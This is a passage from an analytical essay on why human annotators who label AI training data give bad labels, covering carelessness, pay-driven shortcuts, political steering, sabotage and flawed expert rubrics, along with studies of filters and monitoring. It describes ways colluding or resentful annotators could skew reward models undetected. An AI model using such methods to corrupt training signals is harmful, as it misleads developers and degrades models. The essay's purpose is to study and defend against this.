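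Ghafouri and colleagues used the same data when they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they describe a less selective filter. They split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

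Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%. The two counts together come to 18.7%, which may explain the published figure, though that figure could also refer to a subset of the prompts. Either way, the rate would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases. They aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

This filter's measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one topic, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, instead of using repeated questions. Someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 looks more consistent than someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90, even though the second person's ratings vary because the prompts are different. The measure may therefore penalise people for making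 distinctions, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't test this.

The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so dropping their ratings would make a model stricter. If they were answering honestly, the developer would have removed a more permissive view along with the noise. Inconsistency also varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so there is no obvious cutoff for excluding annotators. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted inconsistency.

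Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks between the original and the repeat. On a job with 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250. A vendor could repeat both clear and contested questions. Careless annotators should contradict themselves on both, and people without a settled preference mainly on the contested ones, though Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this prediction. Repeats also can't catch someone who always picks the longer answer or always lies for the same cause, because their answers are consistent.

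### Filters that remove the wrong people

Many vendors and researchers judge annotators by how often they agree with others. An invented example shows what this can miss. Suppose 80% of a project's honest annotators belong to one group and 20% to another. They all read carefully and always agree with their own group, but the two groups disagree on half of the questions. Three other kinds of annotator also work on the project.

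| Annotator | Agrees with the majority group | Agrees with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Honest member of the minority | 50% | 100% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the longer answer, which the majority prefers half the time | 50% | 100% |
| Colluder who reverses an agreed half of the labels | 50% | 100% |

Coin-flippers, length-pickers, colluders and the honest minority all agree with the majority at the same rate. Measuring how often annotators of the same kind agree with each other identifies the coin-flippers, but it can't distinguish the honest minority from the length-pickers or the colluders.

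Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how spam filters affect genuine opinions. They needed datasets that still included known spammers' answers, and found only two among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the people who collected the data had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked everyone by three common methods, removed the lowest scorers, and compared the remaining ratings with those of the known honest annotators. Two of the methods score agreement, and the third, MACE, extends Dawid-Skene to estimate how often each person answers without regard to the task.

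On the opinion survey, no method at any cut-off classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, MACE and one of the agreement methods helped slightly, and did best when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators. Once a filter removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest annotators. The filters also usually reduced the variety of opinion. A vendor that stopped at 5% of the 123 annotators would remove six people, leaving at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the data.

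The filters did poorly because most of the known spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out were less random than honest annotators, often repeating the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers, all three methods were good at finding those who clicked at random. But when the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, both agreement methods missed them in both datasets, and MACE caught them in only one. A filter can therefore remove honest dissenters while keeping annotators who simply give the most common answer.

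The study is subject to the problem it describes, because its list of known spammers comes from earlier checks, including attention checks, and some people on that list may have been honest.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to protect minorities with a method of the same name that uses each annotator's group membership. It estimates a separate right answer for each group and treats annotators as unreliable only when they depart from their own group's answer. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of them in a minority, with five labels on each of 500 questions. As the groups disagreed more, five standard methods, including majority voting and Dawid-Skene, still recovered the majority's answers but recovered fewer of the minority's. Minority members outnumber the others among a question's five annotators only about 6% of the time.

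The simulation also showed how reliable annotators can look unreliable. Ivey and colleagues knew how reliable each simulated annotator was. NUTMEG's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everybody.

NUTMEG's users have to specify which groups matter, and the method assumes that all members of a group who try to answer properly would give the same label. If most of the annotators in one group agreed to misreport in the same direction, NUTMEG would presumably keep their false labels as the group's honest opinion. Ivey and colleagues didn't simulate this case.

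### Changing one condition at a time

An experiment can rule out explanations that answers alone leave open. The vendor changes one condition for a random half of the annotators and compares the two halves. The first two rows below are experimental versions of the two-question test, and the other predictions follow from the definitions of the motives and the survey research on unsettled opinions. All the predictions are inferences, not experimental results.

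| What the vendor changes | Who should answer differently |
|---|---|
| Guarantees pay, whatever the answers | Self-interested annotators, and careless ones who skim to protect their pay |
| Says that it will throw the answers away | Ideological and adversarial annotators |
| Makes checks more frequent or more visible | Self-interested and careless annotators |
| Moves from a neutral topic to a political one | Ideological annotators |
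| Allows more time or gives fewer tasks | Careless annotators who were short of time or tired |
| Rewords the question | People with no settled preference |

Researchers have tried parts of this list, mostly on other kinds of work.

**Use of the answers.** For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told some that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, told others nothing about the purpose, and told the rest that their work would be discarded. Workers were more likely to take part when told they were helping researchers. This complicates the prediction in the table, because telling people that nobody will use their answers can put off honest workers too. A vendor looking for ideological annotators would have to make the same announcement on neutral and political questions and see whether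 it had a bigger effect on the political ones. The experiments with news sites and the ultimatum game, described earlier, also changed what people believed about the use of their answers, but they did not involve paid annotation.

**Monitoring.** Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, varied how closely a company monitored its staff during their normal work. The 768 employees phoned people to ask for donations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. A significant fraction cheated more when monitoring fell, as we would expect of people who cheat whenever they benefit from it, but many others did not. Those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. The experiment thus separated two kinds of employee who might have looked the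 same under constant monitoring.

Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2015), students were paid to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved their work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made them less punctual regardless of the penalties. About 10% of the students stole, with or without monitoring. If annotators react similarly, a vendor that tightens its checks may get better answers to gold questions but worse behaviour elsewhere.

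A fair test of how pay affects work quality has to prevent workers from choosing the better-paid version. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* paid workers $0.05 to sign up for future jobs, then randomly assigned them different pay rates for spotting differences between pairs of images. Hettiachchi and colleagues reviewed experiments on tasks where extra effort helps and report that financial incentives improved quality. They also cite Yin and Chen's finding that bonuses mainly affected moderately engaged workers and had little effect on very engaged or very unengaged ones. An annotator who doesn't respond to a bonus may therefore be either highly conscientious or too disengaged for the bonus to matter.

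The visible gold questions in the face-marking experiment both warned annotators that the requester was checking their work and showed them how to do the task. The gain in accuracy could therefore have come from people who had been cutting corners or from people who had misunderstood the task. To tell these apart, researchers could give one group feedback that doesn't affect their pay or their place on the task, and give another group checks that affect both but provide no feedback. If the first group improved, misunderstanding would be the more likely cause, though feedback may also remind people to pay attention.

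None of these workplace experiments involved people paid to compare chatbot answers, and none compared neutral topics with political ones. An AI developer could run such an experiment at low cost, since it already controls the instructions, the checks and the pay.

Even with a well-designed experiment, a vendor would learn little about a particular annotator. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the vendor would need that person to answer about 290 gold questions (questions with known answers) under each condition, and few annotators will see that many. With 100 annotators under each condition, three gold questions each would be roughly enough, but the result would describe the group and wouldn't identify who was cheating.

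## Which motive dominates in commercial annotation today?

Low effort and cheating for pay are very probably the most common motives, by a wide margin. The rarity of steering and sabotage is much less certain, because vendors hardly look for them and publish almost nothing about the people they remove. On a single topic, a rare motive can do more damage than a common one, especially now that developers use one expert's rubric to score many answers.

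### The case for low effort and money

Annotators have a reason to save time on every paid task, but they have a reason to steer the model only when a task touches a cause they care about. Suppose 10% of annotators cut corners on half their tasks, and 5% would lie about vaccines, which come up in 1% of tasks. Corner-cutting would then affect 5% of all labels, and lies about vaccines would affect 0.05%.

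Many annotators also need the money badly. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills. People in that position have a strong reason to pass the checks and little reason to risk losing their accounts to promote a cause.

People sometimes put in little effort even when they aren't working for pay. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, who had volunteered to take part, about crowdworkers who use chatbots. Nine of these volunteers admitted using AI to answer part of the survey.

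Annotators' admissions to reporters point the same way. The three trainers interviewed by New Scientist, one of the OpenAI contractors, and the retail expert whose target time kept shrinking all said they had used chatbots against the rules. According to 凤凰网, the retail expert switched off the time tracker, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI. By comparison, one contractor has described sabotage, and no annotator seems to have described political steering. This five-to-one count includes only people who talked to journalists, so it is weak evidence of the true ratio.

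Vendors' checks are consistent with this. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* describes flagging people who finish much faster than the median and removing those with too many rejections. The vendors Scale AI and Translated took several measures to keep annotators from using chatbots on the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). None of these checks targets political slant.

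Opinion surveys provide the best evidence on who produces bad data online, because survey researchers have investigated this directly. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey platform CloudResearch. His team held video interviews with people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) whose answers looked machine-made. They were real people, often with poor English, who wanted the fee. Litman also found online groups that traded tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. But a survey about health habits gives people little reason to try to influence the results.

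### Companies find what they look for

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 annotators. A thousand use chatbots, and the vendor's checks catch 30% of them. A hundred steer, and the checks catch 1% of them. The vendor removes 300 people for chatbot use and one for steering, so its records show a ratio of 300 to 1 when the real ratio is 10 to 1. If the checks caught only one steerer in a thousand, the vendor would have the same records even if steering were as common as chatbot use.

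A vendor that catches an annotator steering labels may still record the wrong motive. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight MTurk workers label the political stance of each Reddit post. After noticing that some prolific workers seemed not to read the text, the researchers classed as "malicious" anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, and replaced those workers' labels.

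Most of the removed workers probably did put in little effort. But if the choices were for, against and neither, a worker choosing at random would match the majority about a third of the time, so a score below 25% is worse than chance. Always picking one of the rarer labels to save time would produce that score, and so would deliberately mislabelling posts to help one side. The rule removes workers who do either and classifies them the same way.

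Experience also seems to affect what researchers notice. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had seen chatbot use in their data, compared with 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The experienced researchers may be better at spotting it, or may have run more studies. If many researchers miss chatbot use, which leaves stylistic traces, far more will miss a false political judgment.

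Published removal figures could help, but there are hardly any. In a 2022 passage quoted by Coyne, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had banned "a small number" of annotators for very poor data, but they didn't give the number or the cause. The survey company GroupSolver does publish a monthly removal rate. Its *Data quality report* (2026) gives 56% of completed responses for August, across eight studies, but that figure combines bots, fraud and low-quality answers. A low removal rate wouldn't prove much either. According to *Brexit Means Brexit*, many buyers on MTurk avoid rejecting bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers, so dishonest workers can keep high approval ratings.

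The records therefore can't show how rare steering is. The main reason to think it is rare is the argument from incentives, which a handful of confessions support.

### How far does secrecy prevent steering?

Many annotators don't know who the client is. At Mercor, those who work it out aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues, 凤凰网 reports. Some are so afraid of a slip that they use a second code name for projects in public forums, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

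This secrecy shields individual companies from people with a grudge and makes it hard for people who want to act together to find out who else is on the project. It can also keep people from refusing work they object to. Dias cites an investigation that found Appen's workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit.

Secrecy does little against crude steering, though, because an annotator needs to know only the topic to do it. Players in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining experiments changed their behaviour knowing only that they were training an AI, which annotators usually know too. Secrecy can also fail. Hackers broke into Mercor's systems in early 2026, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that the stolen material appeared to include Slack data.

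If secrecy were the main thing holding steering back, we would expect more of it on projects where annotators know the client or can see that the topic is political. Several such projects exist:

- **Project Lily.** The client was obvious here, and the misconduct that Cox's sources reported on OpenAI projects was mostly chatbot use.
- **Stagecraft.** OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI paid 3,000 to 4,000 specialists at least $50 an hour to write realistic work tasks, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). One told Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026), "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us".
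- **Google's raters at GlobalLogic.** One complained to The Guardian that colleagues were underpaid to build a model "the world doesn't need", as Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes.
- **Fact-checking for Meta in Brazil.** Appen's workers classified posts about politics and a flood disaster, which gave them an obvious opportunity to favour a side. Dias found that they often asked ChatGPT instead, because they had little time and poor guidelines.

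None of these accounts describes steering. The Brazilian project is the most informative of the four because it combined political content with direct contact between workers and a researcher. But Dias was investigating working conditions, and a worker who had favoured one party would have had no reason to mention it.

### Four groups with different temptations

Annotators differ in what they stand to gain, and so in which motive their situation encourages.

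| Segment | What is at stake for the person | Do they know whose model it is? | Motives it mainly invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap crowd platforms | Small fees for each task | Rarely | Careless, self-interested |
| Expert vendors | High hourly pay, easily lost | Sometimes | Self-interested, and adversarial if resentment builds |
| Direct employees | A salary and a career | Yes | Careless; ideological or adversarial in rare cases |
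| Unpaid users who rate answers | Nothing | Yes | Careless, ideological, adversarial |

Carelessness is easiest to demonstrate on crowd platforms, and it varies greatly between them. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Connect and Prolific, people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with its opposite for most pairs. On MTurk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too for over 96% of the pairs. Neither common attention checks nor hiring only workers with high reputations fixed this.

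Estimates of AI use on these platforms range from under 1% to 45%, largely because they measure different things. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for software that completes a survey by itself. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, it found rates of 11% to 16% on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and a critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* said outsiders can't check the results because they don't have access to the detector.

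A person who pastes in a chatbot's sentences would not count as such software. In an earlier study cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they used chatbots for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory that repeatedly saw obvious chatbot text in up to 45% of submissions. Clicking on one of two answers needs no writing, so these rates don't carry over to preference comparisons.

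Expert work pays better, which makes it more worthwhile to fake an identity as well as the work. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* that companies selling access to experts now ask questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

Fraud can also come from the vendor's own staff. In April 2026, Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* reported that an early Mercor employee had embezzled company money. The employee had listed a brother and father as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a summary in CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa?*. Mercor noticed only after several months, when someone saw that contractors had received more than the client, Anthropic, had paid for their work. Mercor says that it recovered the money and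 that clients lost nothing.

Former employees also said that North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to work on projects for Anthropic and other American AI laboratories, which let them see what training data the laboratories were collecting. CzechCrunch doesn't mention false labels, but anyone who can pass a vendor's identity checks under a false name could also submit false labels.

Direct employees are the group we know least about, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of their error rates with contractors'. A secure salary should weaken the temptation to cheat, and a manager can review someone's work over months. One researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks for this reason. But employees know exactly which model they are shaping and may have access to much more of the data, so a hostile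 employee could do more harm.

Unpaid users who click a thumb up or down in a chatbot have no pay to protect, which rules out the self-interested motive as defined here. They also have no particular reason to rate at all, so those who do may be unusually pleased, angry or committed to a cause. Some act in bad faith, like the trolls in Meta's public chatbot data. In 2024 some programmers also sabotaged their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow after it made a deal with OpenAI, according to an Ars Technica headline cited in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025). They damaged text that a model might learn from rather than giving false ratings, but they knew the client and objected to it.

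### One rubric, many answers

The move from simple ratings to expert rubrics gives each annotator more influence. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, each supplied 1% of the labels, and the reward model learned from everyone's labels together. Now suppose 100 experts write 20 rubrics each, and the chatbot produces 100 answers for every task. Each expert still covers 1% of the tasks, but that expert's rubrics alone determine how 2,000 answers are scored. Other experts' rubrics affect those answers only indirectly, through what the chatbot learns on similar tasks.

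A rubric's point values matter as much as its criteria. A hypothetical rubric for a question about a medicine gives 2 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about interactions, 5 for plain language and 10 for staying under 200 words. An answer with the wrong dose can still get 18 of the 20 points. A correct, clear answer that includes the warning but is too long gets 10, so training on this rubric rewards the dangerous answer.

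Real rubrics may contain milder versions of this error. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked whether expert-written rubrics gave more points to the more essential criteria, and found the reverse in 10 of 48. The "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential was an AI model playing five characters, so some of the experts who wrote those ten rubrics may have known better than the panel. Nothing suggests that any of them misallocated points on purpose.

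A bad rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on the Qwen3 model picked the better of two answers 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a bad one, which is no better than chance. The experiment exaggerates the effect somewhat, because another model had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by whether they favoured the right answer.

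Human judges depend on rubrics too. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% with rubrics written by a chatbot. An expert who secretly has a chatbot write the rubric may therefore mislead even a careful judge. The extra influence experts gain by writing rubrics also increases the harm from ordinary shortcuts, which are far more common than sabotage.

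Vendors do have other people review rubrics. Each Stagecraft submission went through two reviews at Handshake and one at OpenAI. If each reviewer independently missed a given fault half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, however. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, an independent expert judged whether each criterion was valid and agreed with 93.9% of them. This tests the listed criteria well, but it would not reveal that an author writing about rent control had listed every argument against it and none in favour, since each listed criterion could be valid. Reviewers also read a random subset of the rubrics for overall quality, which might reveal such a gap in that subset.

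### Professionals who train their replacements

Experts have another reason to do the job badly, because many think they are helping to automate their own profession. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes Katya, the copywriter who lost her work to ChatGPT, who felt that Mercor was inviting her to teach a model "the worst version of it imaginable". An Emmy-winning documentary maker wrote to a colleague about being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave, according to 凤凰网. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who rated clips for Mercor, joked about this with her friends.

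The people interviewed often express resentment but seldom describe doing deliberate damage. The colleague who received the shovel message is a screenwriter and single mother who said she needed the money. Sabotage would risk that income and probably wouldn't save her profession, because the vendor can hire someone else. Resentment may more often make people feel entitled to cut corners, as the study of telephone fundraisers described earlier suggests.

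An expert who did want to protect their profession could withhold some of what they know. A pilot could write a competent rubric for a flight-planning task but leave out one check they had learned from experience. A reviewer without that experience wouldn't notice the omission, and one who noticed would probably attribute it to haste. There is no evidence that anyone is doing this, but ordinary quality checks would be unlikely to find any.

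### The most common motive and the most harmful one

In the vaccine example, liars produced only 0.05% of all labels but 5% of the labels on vaccines, the same share as the people cutting corners. Suppose honest annotators split 55–45 on those questions. If the corner-cutters answer at random, they lower the preferred answer's share from 55% to 54.75%. If the liars all choose the other answer, they lower it from 55% to 52.25%, a drop eleven times as large.

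Annotators who take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer or copying the same chatbot, do as much damage as annotators who lie deliberately wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and they do it on every topic. Shared shortcuts are therefore the best candidate for the most harmful distortion overall, though steering and sabotage are more dangerous on narrow topics that only one or two specialists label. Nobody has measured either kind of harm in a commercial model, so this ranking is based on arithmetic and laboratory experiments.

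Different data would settle the two questions. To find out how common each motive is, vendors and researchers could combine three sources:

- **Random relabelling.** The vendor takes a random sample of finished comparisons, including ones that no check has flagged, and gives them to other annotators with secure pay and plenty of time. The rate of disagreement, compared with the rate between two careful people, indicates how many labels are bad. The sample can also reveal a political tilt. If the old and new labels differ on 30% of comparisons, reliably detecting a five-point tilt takes about 940 comparisons. The two groups need a similar political mix, and a tilt could still come from a chatbot that many annotators had copied.
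- **Anonymous surveys of annotators.** In a method called randomised response, people secretly roll a die, say "yes" on a one or two, and otherwise answer truthfully. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the total reveals the rate. With 1,000 respondents, a true rate of 20% for chatbot use comes out with a margin of about five points either way. That is good enough for a common practice and useless for sabotage at 1%, which would take about 20,000 respondents to measure within one point. Some people also say yes to everything, so the survey should ask about something impossible, such as work on a project that never existed.
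- **Removal figures by cause.** Vendors would have to publish how many people they checked, how many they removed for each reason, and whether a random audit or a suspicious pattern led to the removal. Survey researchers already pool rates of inattention, AI-written answers and duplicate accounts on Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*. Annotation has no equivalent, and the hub's three categories would not cover steering.

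Measuring harm requires access to the model. A developer that knows who gave each label could remove all labels from, for example, annotators confirmed to have used chatbots, retrain the reward model, and compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of labels at random. To check rubrics, it could have a second expert write new ones for a random 5% of tasks without seeing the originals, then test whether both rubrics for a task produce the same ranking of the same answers. For 2,000 tasks, that would mean 100 new rubrics, which would cost about $20,000 at four hours per rubric and $50 an hour.
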